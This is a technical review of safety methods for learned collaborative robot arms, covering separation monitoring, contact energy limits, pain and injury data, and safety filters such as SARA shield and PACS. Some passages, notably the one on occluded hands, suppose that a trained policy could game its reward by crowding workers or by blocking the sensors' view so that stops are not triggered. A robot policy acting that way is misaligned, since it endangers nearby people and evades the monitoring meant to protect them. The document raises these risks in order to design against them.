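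In the worked example, assuming a speed of 2 meters per second instead of 1.6 increases the separation distance from 1.09 meters to 1.25. Both distances are over half a meter, so the rule permits the lower speed. But the main benefit of continuous measurement is that it lets people come closer than half a meter, where the rule does not permit the lower speed. Thumm and colleagues give 1.6 meters per second as an example of a limit for every part of the body. In 0.1 seconds, a hand moving at 2 meters per second travels 4 centimeters further than one moving at 1.6, which is a fifth of the 0.2-meter gap. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* uses 2 meters per second in its experiments, which is the better choice for close work.

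People can approach faster than even the higher speed. ISO's values apply to people aged 14 and over and exclude running, jumping and falling, and ISO notes that other kinds of approach can also be faster. A freely falling body reaches 1.6 meters per second after a drop of 13 centimeters and 2.0 after 20, so a worker who trips and falls towards the table can easily exceed both speeds. Someone who runs towards the slower arm at 4 meters per second from 1.09 meters away will reach it while it is still moving at 0.59 meters per second, so SSM would reduce the severity of the collision but not prevent it.

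The robot standard, ISO (2025), still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and only that edition applies. The robot standard also excludes sites open to the public. A robot in a shop, where a child might run towards it, therefore needs its own evidence about how fast people approach.

### What frequent stops encourage

A robot that keeps stopping produces less, which gives its users a reason to shrink its safety margins. Lowering the assumed human speed from 1.6 to 1.0 meters per second would reduce the slower arm's separation distance from 1.09 to 0.85 meters. Higher output might be the only visible effect for years, because the shorter distance can cause an accident only when someone approaches quickly while the arm is moving fast towards them.

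The revised robot standard makes this kind of tampering harder. Hartmann and colleagues report that it requires checksums for safety settings and protection against unauthorized changes, and gives guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at loading stations. These measures work less well against an optimistic value that someone entered in good faith at the start, such as a stopping time measured with an empty gripper.

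Training also gives the policy an incentive to lose less time to stops, though the policy can't change the margin if the monitoring system is separate. It could learn to keep out of the person's way. If stops are short, it could also learn to move right up to the limit, wait there, and continue as soon as the person withdraws. If people tend to pull their hands back when the arm swings towards them, training may reinforce the swing because it clears the way. An arm that crowds people like this could comply with the separation formula at every moment and still be unpleasant to work beside.

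### Scheduling work around a person

Marzi's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Proactive Human Avoidance in Collaborative Logistics*, used reinforcement learning to choose the robot's next task so that it stops less often. The simulated robot moves along a rail, packs components into small boxes, and puts them into crates. A simulated person restocks the line and enters the robot's work areas. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows the robot when the person is less than 1.5 meters away and stops it when the person is less than 0.5 meters away.

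The policy only chooses the next task, which can be a packing task, a tool change or waiting, and a conventional controller carries out the motion. A filter removes tasks that are impossible at that moment, such as moving a full crate when there isn't one. Each useful action earns 0.75 points, each completed crate 2, and the whole job 15. Time carries a small penalty, which is three times as large for waiting as for working for the same period. Coming too close to the person carries a 10-point penalty and ends the training episode.

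For comparison, Marzi trained a greedy policy without the proximity penalty. Both policies had to deliver three full crates.

| Policy | Average time | Average safety stops |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 24.3 minutes | 19.8 |
| Trained to avoid the person | 26.7 minutes | 0.5 |

The greedy policy took the most direct routes and waited whenever it was stopped. It triggered a stop about every 74 seconds, while the cautious policy triggered one about every 53 minutes. The cautious policy learned to wait when the person was approaching, and to pick up the tool for jobs on the opposite side of the table from where the person was about to work.

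The thesis starts from the complaint that safety stops reduce throughput, but in its comparison the greedy policy stopped 40 times as often and finished 9% sooner. Each stop avoided added about 7.5 seconds on average. If each stop in a real factory took 7.5 seconds longer than in the simulation, for instance because a worker had to restart the robot, the two policies would be about equally fast. If the extra delay were shorter, a company that values only output would choose the greedy policy. Marzi argues that the extra time is worthwhile because a robot that stops less often is more predictable and comfortable to work with. That is plausible, but the simulated person was a moving block, so the experiment can't show how people would feel about either robot.

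The simulator also gave the policy the area the person was heading for, which a real robot would have to infer. Marzi names this as a limitation. A wrong guess would probably cause more stops, but it should not cause a collision as long as SSM keeps working beneath the policy. This makes scheduling a good use for a learned policy.

### Hidden hands and people from behind

SSM depends on accurate information about where people are. Suppose a worker's hand is hidden behind a bin or under the robot arm, and the nearest visible part of the body is an elbow 0.4 meters further away. If the system treats hidden space as empty, it will base the speed limit on the distance to the elbow and allow a speed that is too high for the distance to the hand.

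A safer system would assume that the hidden hand could be anywhere it might have reached since the sensors last saw it. At 2.0 meters per second, a hand can travel 0.6 meters in 0.3 seconds, so the arm soon has to stop. Such stops could be frequent at a sorting table, where the arm itself often blocks the view. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) added a check for blocked views to a system that tracks people with several laser scanners. Such a check is more important for robots that learn, because if hidden hands do not trigger stops during training, the policy can get more reward by moving in ways that block the sensors' view.

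A person who approaches from behind the robot may be outside the cameras' view until they are close. If the cameras cover only half a meter beyond the arm on that side, someone could step into view at that distance at any time, so the arm has to stay below 0.23 meters per second there even when the cameras show nobody. A floor scanner that covers the area behind the robot would allow higher speeds and would not need to distinguish a co-worker from a passer-by.

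The gripper's direction can be misleading, because the elbow may swing backwards while the gripper moves forwards. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* notes that engineers generally calculate the separation for every pair of moving parts, although its own system treats the person as a single rigid body. A system that follows only the worker at the table does not protect a second person. Hartmann and colleagues list the number of people among the details that the instructions for an SSM application must now include.

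### Handing over an object

Automation World reports that SSM permits no contact while the robot is moving. This rules out an ordinary handover, in which the arm brings the object to the person's hand and adjusts as the hand moves.

The robot can still hold out a part and stop, and the person can then step forward and take it. With the numbers above, the arm would have to stop before the person's hand came within 0.36 meters, and stay still until the hand had withdrawn. The gripper also has to move close to the person's fingers to release the part. This slow handover may be acceptable for an occasional part, but it does not work for tasks in which the robot has to move while the person is touching it, such as carrying a long panel together. Those tasks need a limit on how hard the robot can press or strike.

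## Permissible contact: limits on impact energy and force

Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact below limits for pain or injury, so the sorting arm no longer has to stop whenever a hand comes within 0.36 meters. But an assessor has to know how hard the arm could hit each part of the body and whether that part could move out of the way. A learned policy can change both from one cycle to the next.

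### Free and clamped contact

In unconstrained contact, the struck body part can move away, as when the gripper swings sideways into a raised hand. In constrained contact, the robot clamps the body part against something, as when the gripper comes down on a hand resting on the table.

During the first half second of a contact, the transient phase, the force rises to a peak as the body slows the arm's moving mass. In the quasi-static phase that follows, the force comes from the motors and lasts until they stop pushing. A free hand has usually moved away from the gripper by then, so this phase matters mainly when a body part is clamped.

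A robot can limit the steady force by detecting the contact and backing off, but it reacts too late to limit the peak. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum against the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men. The force peaked after 29 to 41 milliseconds on average. The robot arm that Thumm and colleagues used takes up to 100 milliseconds to react to a contact, so it has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone to keep the peak force within the limit.

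Free contact is gentler because part of the arm's energy goes into moving the hand. If an arm with moving mass $m_r$ hits a resting hand of mass $m_h$ at speed $v$, the energy available to deform the tissue is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}\,v^2$$

When a robot arm of 4.26 kilograms hits a hand of 0.6 kilograms that is free to move, the hand's tissue absorbs about an eighth of the arm's kinetic energy. A clamped hand behaves as if its mass were infinite, so the tissue may have to absorb all of the arm's energy.

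### From energy to speed

The mass in these calculations is the reflected mass, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact in the direction of the collision. It depends on the arm's posture. An outstretched arm is hard to push back along its length but gives way more easily to a push from the side. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) searched for a posture that lowered the reflected mass and reached 1.50 kilograms with a screwdriver, compared with 3 to 6 kilograms for a typical lightweight arm. The 2024 final draft of the robot standard instead uses half the robot's total mass, which Thumm and colleagues reject as incorrect.

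An arm with reflected mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy $T = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so an energy limit $T_{\max}$ allows a speed of

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,T_{\max}}{m}}$$

Standards also express limits as forces. To convert between the two, engineers treat the body part as a spring of stiffness $K$. A spring compressed by a force $F$ stores $F^2/2K$ of energy, and if it absorbs all of the contact energy $T$, the peak force is

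$$F = \sqrt{2KT}$$

If a hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter, a contact energy of 0.49 joules produces a peak force of 271 newtons and compresses the hand by 3.6 millimeters. This is only an estimate, because real tissue stiffens under load and absorbs some of the energy.

Thumm and colleagues use the limits below in SARA shield, their safety filter for PFL. The "edged" tool is a pointed metal corner. The speeds apply to a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value they calculated for their robot arm in a collision test.

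| Contact | Clamped: energy limit | Clamped: top speed | Free: energy limit | Free: top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, edged | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Chest, blunt | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Chest, edged | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.2 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Face, blunt | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Face, edged | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

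A common rule is that any contact below 0.25 meters per second is safe, and the 2024 draft includes it as a reduced-speed mode. At that speed, this arm has 0.133 joules of energy. That is well within the limit for a blunt contact with a hand, but 21% above the limit for the face and almost seven times the limit for an edged tool that clamps a hand. The draft restricts the rule to blunt surfaces, which excludes the edged tool but still allows blunt contact with the face.

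The rule fails because it ignores mass. At 0.25 meters per second, a blunt contact stays within the limit for reflected masses up to 15.7 kilograms at the hand, but only up to 3.5 kilograms at the face. The rule can also be needlessly strict, since this arm could safely touch a hand at almost twice that speed.

Training for speed can easily push a robot past the energy limit. An arm that passes a hand at 0.40 meters per second has 0.34 joules of energy. If the policy then learns to do the job in 7 seconds instead of 10, with the arm moving proportionally faster, the energy rises to 0.70 joules and exceeds the limit. A heavy part also reduces the margin. With 2 kilograms in the gripper, the top permissible speed for blunt contact with a hand drops from 0.48 to about 0.40 meters per second.

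### How SARA shield classifies contacts

A robot that cannot tell whether a contact would be free or clamped has to obey the stricter clamped limit everywhere. SARA shield avoids this by computing reachable sets, which contain all positions the person and the robot could occupy within a given time. It uses these sets to find possible contacts and classify each as free or clamped. If a planned motion would bring too much energy to a possible contact, the robot instead carries out the last braking motion that passed the check.

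The robot can clamp a hand against a fixed object or between two of its own parts. A cautious first test treats clamping as possible whenever the hand could touch both surfaces. At a table that would be almost all the time, so SARA shield rules out clamping if any of these conditions holds:

- The gap between the surfaces stays wider than the body part. The researchers use body measurements that cover 95% of people, and assume that someone informs the system about unusually large users.
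- Every point on the robot part is moving away from the other surface. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because one end of a forearm can rise while the other comes down.
- The robot's design prevents those two parts from closing on a person.

If two hands could be on top of each other, the system adds their thicknesses together and applies the stricter of their limits.

When the sorting arm carries a part across the table at chest height, a contact with a raised hand would usually be free. When it reaches down into the pile, it could clamp a hand. Classifying a contact as free or clamping depends on a complete model of everything fixed that a person could be pressed against. If somebody leaves a crate on the table, it creates a new clamping point, and the system could wrongly treat a contact there as free. The pile poses the same problem because its shape changes with every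 part the arm removes.

### How much motion the robot keeps

To measure how much this helps, Thumm and colleagues recorded 30 three-minute trials of six people doing five tasks in the robot's workspace, such as stacking blocks and putting in screws. The robot stood still during the recordings. The researchers then simulated an arm moving back and forth between two points on the table among the recorded people. They measured how much of its normal motion the arm completed under each safety method.

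| Method, with a blunt gripper | Normal motion retained |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Dynamic SSM: stop as late as possible without contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Allowing slow contact accounts for most of the improvement over dynamic SSM, adding 23 percentage points. Classifying the contacts adds another 10 points and removes more than half of the remaining loss.

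The fixed stop zone performs so badly partly because the tasks kept people inside it most of the time. It would lose much less motion if people visited the robot only twice an hour. The recorded people couldn't react to the arm, but a test with a real arm gave similar results, with SARA shield retaining 93.7% of normal motion and dynamic SSM 55.9%. The simulated arm followed a simple pick-and-place path, so these figures don't show how much motion a learned policy would lose if it kept heading for the same places as the person's hands.

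### Testing the limits with real collisions

The researchers also tested whether the arm kept to its limits. For clamped contact, they drove it against a force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They measured five collisions for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 collisions exceeded its force limit.

This is good evidence that the arm slows down as intended when the system knows where the person is. The researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test did not cover errors in tracking people. For the sharp tools, they calculated the force limits from the energy limits with the spring formula, so meeting those limits doesn't show that skin would stay intact.

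For free contact, the robot arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, and the researchers calculated the transferred energy from the height of its swing. With energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules, the pendulum never received more than the limit. The paper argues that the robot arm's own energy can't have been higher than the pendulum's, but conservation of energy implies that it can't have been lower, because the robot arm can keep some energy or lose it as heat. The test shows that little energy reached the pendulum, which matters most to a person whose arm is free to swing back, but it is weaker evidence about the robot arm's total energy.

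### Pain or injury?

All of these speeds depend on the energy limits, and researchers disagree about how to set those limits. Under the ISO/TS 15066 specification, an unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the specification's limits preliminary because they come from unverified figures in the literature. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, increasing the load until it became slightly painful, and nobody was injured.

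Behrens and colleagues expect pain limits to make robots slow, and suggest that future standards should also consider limits based on the onset of injury. In early studies, the force that caused bruising or swelling was about three times the force that caused pain. Under the spring formula, tripling the force limit raises the energy limit ninefold and the speed limit threefold, so the arm in the example could touch a hand at 1.44 meters per second instead of 0.48.

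That would remove much of the drawback of PFL, but there is little evidence for the factor of three. Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study that had looked for the onset of injury in several people. The gap between pain and injury also protects people when the engineer's estimate of mass or stiffness is wrong. An arm that sorts 514 parts an hour could also hurt someone many times a day without bruising them.

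A pain limit also permits some painful contact. Behrens and colleagues set theirs at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, following the specification's practice for clamping. Three quarters of people have a lower threshold, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt them.

### Whose pain counts

People vary widely in what they can tolerate. In tests by Behrens and colleagues, the threshold for a blunt impact on the back of the hand averaged 209 newtons, with a standard deviation of 96. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports similarly wide variation among 40 men, who reached the most pain they could bear at roughly four times the force at which pain began.

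At many places on the body, men and women tolerate different amounts of force. In the statistical model of Behrens and colleagues, men tolerate about 1.7 times as much force as women in a blunt impact on the breastbone. Their proposed limit of 110 newtons assumes a workforce that is 70% male, and the same model gives roughly 75 newtons for an all-female workforce. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 people, all of them men.

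Force limits can depend as much on the test method as on the people tested. For an impact on the upper arm, ISO/TS 15066 allows 300 newtons. Han and colleagues found limits of 272 newtons with a rounded surface and 168 with a wedge, while Behrens and colleagues found a limit of 115. The highest limit allows 2.6 times the speed of the lowest and 6.8 times the energy. Han and colleagues left the arm free to move and tested only young men, while Behrens and colleagues strapped the arm in place and used a smaller contact surface. The strapped arm is probably the better model for clamping, and the free arm for an ordinary bump.

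The specification's impact limits are twice its clamping limits. In tests by Behrens and colleagues, the ratio for blunt surfaces averaged 1.8 but ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so doubling sets the impact limit too high for some parts of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the specification describes its data as limited and open to revision. It also notes that the permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so halving the area halves the permissible speed.

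### Evidence from pigs, chickens and cadavers

Researchers can't test sharp tools on volunteers, so Kirschner and colleagues dropped metal wedges, corners and thin sheets onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks, with each specimen resting on a solid base as if clamped. They carried out 351 impacts on pig specimens and 117 on chicken specimens, with only three repeats of each condition, and did not attempt a statistical analysis. SARA shield's limits for clamped contact with sharp tools come from this study.

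The metal corner cut pig skin at an average of 496 newtons and chicken skin at 78. Pig skin can be much thicker than the skin on the back of a human hand, and slaughterhouses treat it with heat, which toughens it. Limits based on pigs may therefore be too lenient for human skin. Chicken skin is thinner than human skin, and chicken bones are hollow. Neither animal can be used to study bruising, because the tissue is dead.

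Pig results match human results more closely for broken bones. The thin sheet broke or marked pig bones at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons. In an earlier study of human cadaver fingers caught in car windows, most fractures occurred between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, with at least one outlier as low as 291. Behrens and colleagues consider cadaver and animal data a poor basis for pain limits, because such experiments often use loads that would cause fatal injuries.

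In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied free contact using one pendulum to represent the robot and another to carry pig feet. In 720 impacts, sharp tools injured free specimens only at more than twice the robot mass and speed needed to injure clamped ones. Thumm and colleagues put the difference in speed at 5 to 20 times, but their energy limits for the hand imply only about 3 to 6 times.

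Speeds below 0.5 meters per second prevented most cuts. With the pig's foot on the heavier of two pendulums, which had an effective mass of 6.4 kilograms, the metal corner still cut the skin in 17% of impacts at these speeds. A person's chest is heavier and recoils less, but SARA shield uses limits from these pig-foot tests for sharp contact with the chest.

The limits also combine two standards of harm. SARA shield allows a wedge to hit a free hand with 2.0 joules but limits a blunt surface to 0.49 joules, even though a wedge is no gentler. The blunt limit comes from research on human pain, and the wedge limit from visible damage to dead pigs. Until somebody has measured both in the same way, it would be sensible never to allow a sharp tool more energy than a blunt one.

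### When the person moves into the robot

As in most work on power and force limiting (PFL), Thumm and colleagues assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. Under this assumption, the closing speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. Yet when predicting where contact could occur, they assume that a hand can move at 1.6 meters per second in any direction.

If the arm moves at 0.48 meters per second and hits a free hand moving toward it at 1.6 meters per second, the energy available to deform the tissue is 1.14 joules. If the hand is at rest, the energy is 0.06 joules.

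The assumption can reasonably be defended, but only for blunt surfaces. A hand that swings into a stationary arm at 1.6 meters per second produces 0.67 joules, more than the blunt limit of 0.49, so no limit on the robot's speed could prevent such a contact. People also knock their hands against tables and shelves and do not consider the furniture unsafe.

### A policy that picks up a knife

Suppose someone leaves a craft knife in the pile, and the sorting arm's policy picks it up like any other part. With an empty gripper, the arm could come down near a hand at 0.48 meters per second, but the limit with an edged tool is 0.10 meters per second. If the filter still applies the limit for blunt contact, the knife could pin the hand to the table with almost 25 times the permissible energy. Even the 0.30-joule cap that Mulkana and colleagues used for gentle handovers would be 15 times the permissible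 energy for the knife.

An engineer who mounts a screwdriver on a conventional arm knows the hazard before the arm moves. When a learned policy chooses the tool, there is little reason to expect it to slow down by itself for a dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues note that data on failed and nearly failed contacts are scarce, and that large robot models still misjudge force limits. SARA shield can apply different limits to different tool shapes, but the researchers specified the shape themselves before each test.

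The simplest solution is to assume that the gripper always holds something sharp. In the simulations this barely restricted the robot, which retained 92.5% of its motion with sharp tools and 92.6% with a blunt one. But most possible contacts there were free, and the limits for free contact with the hand are more lenient for wedges and sheets than for a blunt tool. The sorting arm, however, reaches down beside people's hands for every part, and covering the last 10 centimeters at 0.10 meters per second instead of 0.48 would add about 0.8 seconds to each descent.

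Alternatively, the system could identify each object and relax the limit only for those it recognizes as blunt. The arm would be faster, but safety would then depend on the classifier. If it mistook a knife for a pen, the system would relax the limit while the arm held a knife. The system would also have to add the blade to its model of the robot's shape. Otherwise it would calculate the distance to a person from the gripper, even though the tip of the blade might be 15 centimeters closer.

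Even the edged limit may be too high for a knife. The experiments used a right-angled aluminum corner that struck the skin head-on, whereas a blade also cuts by sliding across it. A blade that slides along a forearm may have almost no speed towards the person, so a limit based on that speed would not prevent the injury. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) points out that existing energy limits do not cover such shearing contact, and reports new tests on pig paws to begin addressing this.

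A knife can still cut someone after the arm holding it has stopped, because the person can run a hand into the blade. The arm should not pick up a knife near people, or should carry one only while speed and separation monitoring (SSM) keeps everyone out of reach. If someone walks up while the arm is holding the knife, the arm also needs a way to cover the blade or turn it away from the person before stopping.

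## Safety filters: checking a learned motion before the robot executes it

Separation distances and energy limits protect the person at the sorting table only if the arm stays within them at every moment, and training does not guarantee that a policy will keep it there. A safety filter enforces these limits from outside the policy. Some filters brake when a motion is dangerous, and others steer the arm away from the person. The choice affects what engineers can prove about the robot and how often it finishes its task.

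### Keeping a braking motion in reserve

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained a simulated arm by RL behind a filter that always has a verified braking motion ready. The policy chose a new target for the joints five times a second, and the filter ran 250 times a second. In each 4-millisecond cycle, the filter goes through four steps:

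1. Take the next 4 milliseconds of intended motion and append a failsafe trajectory, which here is a full braking motion along the same path.
2. Compute the reachable set of the arm over this combined motion, and the reachable set of every part of the person's body over the same period. The person's set starts from the latest measured position and grows at an assumed top speed.
3. Divide the period into short intervals and check whether the two sets overlap in any of them.
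4. If they never overlap, execute the 4 milliseconds of intended motion and keep the new braking motion in reserve. Otherwise, run the last braking motion that passed the check.

If the arm comes to rest at time $t_S$, the condition in the third step is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{arm}}([t_{k-1}, t_k]) \cap \mathcal{R}_{\text{person}}([t_{k-1}, t_k]) = \varnothing \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, S$$

Checking each interval separately lets the arm cross a spot before the person could reach it. Thumm and Althoff enclose each human limb and each robot link in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, to keep the calculation fast. One check takes about half a millisecond.

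Suppose the sorting arm moves straight towards a hand at 1 meter per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimeters to brake. In the 0.304 seconds before it stops, the arm covers about 15 centimeters, and a hand moving at 2 meters per second covers 61 centimeters. If the hand is 90 centimeters away, the check passes. Once the gap falls below about 76 centimeters, the check fails and the arm starts to brake. If the hand then moves away, a later check passes and the arm speeds up again.

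Frequent checks let the robot work much closer to people. If the filter checked each of the policy's decisions only once, it would have to verify 0.2 seconds of motion plus the braking. The hand could cover a meter in that time and the arm 35 centimeters, so the arm would have to start braking at 1.35 meters instead of 0.76.

### Why the guarantee lasts

The proof shows by induction that the arm has a safe braking motion available at the start of every cycle. This holds in the first cycle because the arm starts at rest and can stay there. If it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next, whether or not the new check passes. If the check passes, the arm executes 4 milliseconds of motion that cannot hit anyone and has a new verified braking motion ready at the end. If the check fails, the arm starts or continues the old braking motion, and the rest of that motion is available in the next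 cycle. The old check remains valid because its reachable set already included everything the person could do before the arm stopped.

The policy does not appear anywhere in this argument. The guarantee is the same for a well-trained policy, an untrained one and one that somebody retrained last night. This is a major advantage for a learned robot, because engineers do not have to repeat the proof each time the policy changes. But the proof does depend on several assumptions about the arm, the sensors and the person:

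- The arm starts in a safe state.
- No part of the body moves faster than the assumed limit, which is 2 meters per second for Thumm and Althoff.
- The sensors locate every person, with a known maximum error and delay.
- The arm follows the planned motion, including the braking motion, within a known error. The 2022 version assumes perfect tracking, and later versions add a margin.

A learned policy can still violate the last assumption. If it picks up a part so heavy that the arm brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared instead of 3.33, stopping from 1 meter per second takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3. In that time the arm travels 5 centimeters further than planned and the person's hand up to 20 centimeters further, so the filter starts braking up to 25 centimeters too late.

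The guarantee also permits some contact. In Thumm and Althoff's main experiment, about 10% of episodes with the filter ended when the simulated person walked into the arm. They count these collisions as safe because the arm had already stopped.

Without the filter, the moving arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes. Both versions reached their target about 65% of the time, and the person was blocking the way in most of the filtered arm's failures. In a second experiment, the person always stood in the direct path. The unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them after that, and it never learned to get past the person. A large collision penalty did not help. The filtered policy learned to go around the person, probably because collisions no longer ended its attempts early. Both experiments were simulated and used slight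 variations of a single recorded human movement.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) can also guide the arm around a person, and it does not need a complete stopping motion for each check. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is at least zero in the safe region and negative outside it. The robot may then choose only actions $u$ for which

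$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $a$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all. The condition implies that $h$ never drops below $h(0)e^{-at}$, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

When the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter finds the nearest one that satisfies it by solving a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers can solve in about a millisecond:

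$$\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

For the sorting arm, $h$ could be the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand minus a margin of 10 centimeters. With $a = 2$ per second and the gripper 20 centimeters from a still hand, $h$ is 0.1 meters and the gripper may approach at up to 0.2 meters per second. If the policy proposes 0.5 meters per second towards the hand and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper moves past the hand on a different path. A filter that only slowed the arm along its original path would reduce both speeds to 0.2.

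The hand's movement also changes $h$. If the hand comes towards the gripper at 1.6 meters per second, the arm has to retreat at at least 1.4 meters per second to satisfy the condition. If the arm can't move that fast, or a wall blocks its retreat, no action satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

The engineer decides what the robot does then. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that logs the problem and executes the policy's original action. That may be acceptable in a study of objects a robot should not knock over, but near a person the robot should at least brake.

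In simulation, the robot disturbed a designated object in 65.6% of episodes without Agarwal's filter and 27.3% with it, averaged over six patterns of object movement. Better perception would not eliminate the remaining disturbances. In the pattern with the largest net displacement, the collision rate with the filter was 22.4%, and it was still 18.4% when the filter received the object's exact shape and motion. On a small real arm, the filter reduced the number of episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3. Agarwal presents these as empirical results and does not claim a guarantee for the deployed system.

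### Giving the policy only permitted actions

A third approach changes the set of actions that the policy can choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) translates the policy's output into motions that respect the constraints. The policy has its full range of movement when the robot is far from a person. As the robot approaches, the range of motions towards the person shrinks, to nothing at the boundary. The policy can then learn by ordinary RL, and its exploration stays close to the permitted region.

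Researchers trained a simulated robot to deliver a cup of water past a person who ignored it. Training took 2 million steps, with about nine collisions on average. In 25 trials with a real person, who looked at a phone while reaching for objects, the robot never touched the person and succeeded 96% of the time. The translation has to be right at every step, so it needs precise control of the arm and what the researchers called "perfect perception", for which they used motion capture.

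### PACS: braking along the intended path

If a policy was trained by imitation, a filter that pushes the arm off its path can start the arm drifting away from the demonstrations, and the filter may then have to correct it repeatedly.

Römer and colleagues designed their filter, PACS, to avoid this. It takes the whole sequence of actions the policy outputs, turns it into a smooth path and changes only the speed along that path. A reachability check with a backup braking motion determines how fast the arm may move. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same when the arm is slowed.

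The filter was tested on a real arm in three tasks. In the first, the arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. In the second, it took a block from a moving hand, and in the third, it put a fork into a mouth. Each policy made 30 attempts with the filter and 30 without. Any contact with the moving arm was prohibited in the sorting task, and the arm's energy was limited in the other two.

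| Task and type of policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Without the filter, the policies broke a limit in every attempt and were in violation 56% of the time on average. They broke none with the filter, and their success rate stayed near 80%.

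During sorting, the arm counted as violating the limit whenever it was moving and the person could have reached it before it stopped, even if they never touched. For feeding, the researchers used the energy limit for an eye, 0.001 joules. An arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value from the earlier contact example, exceeds that limit at about 2 centimeters per second. The 56% therefore measures how often safety depended on the person not making an unlucky movement, rather than how often someone was injured.

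The absence of violations shows that the filter applied its rule in real time, because a violation is defined using the same kind of reachable sets as the filter. It does not show that those sets contained every movement a person might make, and 30 attempts without a violation are too few to reveal much about rare failures. For the measured feeding trials, the researchers used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and they tried the task with a real person only as a demonstration.

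On the sorting task, a CBF filter succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 80% for PACS. The CBF filter often pushed the gripper into positions not covered by the training data, and the policy struggled to recover. Its successful attempts took 35.8 seconds on average, compared with 32.6 seconds for PACS.

In three simulated tasks with a moving ball, the gap was even larger. PACS succeeded in about 70% of attempts, the CBF filter in 4%, and the original controller, with no filter, in 91%. Nearly all of the drop from 91% to 70% came from converting the policy's commands for the gripper into commands for the joints, a step in fitting the filter to an existing robot. The drop appeared even with the braking turned off.

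PACS also made the arm faster when nobody was near. Its path-smoothing component optimizes the motion for speed within the joint limits, which reduced the sorting time from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds. A safety component can therefore increase a robot's speed, though here the check on braking distance accounts for the increase.

### VLPSA: a barrier function that improved success

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, obtained nearly the opposite result with a CBF. They tested a VLA on simulated tabletop tasks with extra obstacles that were not in its training. Over 1,600 episodes, their filter raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% and the success rate from 49.1% to 55.5%.

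They calculate the barrier function from depth measurements by solving Poisson's equation in the free space around the robot:

$$\nabla^2 h = f, \quad f < 0, \qquad \text{with } h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

The solution resembles a membrane fixed at the obstacles and bulging upwards between them. It is positive in free space and smooth enough to differentiate, whatever shape the obstacles have. The filter applies the CBF condition to hundreds of points spread over the arm and any object in the gripper.

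The two studies posed different problems, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a CBF filter helps or harms a learned policy. In the sorting task, the obstacle was a person who would soon move away, so waiting caused little delay and leaving the path was risky. The obstacles in the simulated clutter did not move, so a robot that only slowed down along its path would stop in front of a box and wait forever. It had to go around. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and left static ones to future work.

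The unfiltered robots also failed for different reasons. The policies in the PACS study could finish their tasks while breaking the limits, so enforcing the limits could hardly improve success. In the clutter, collisions ended some attempts, so preventing collisions let the robot finish.

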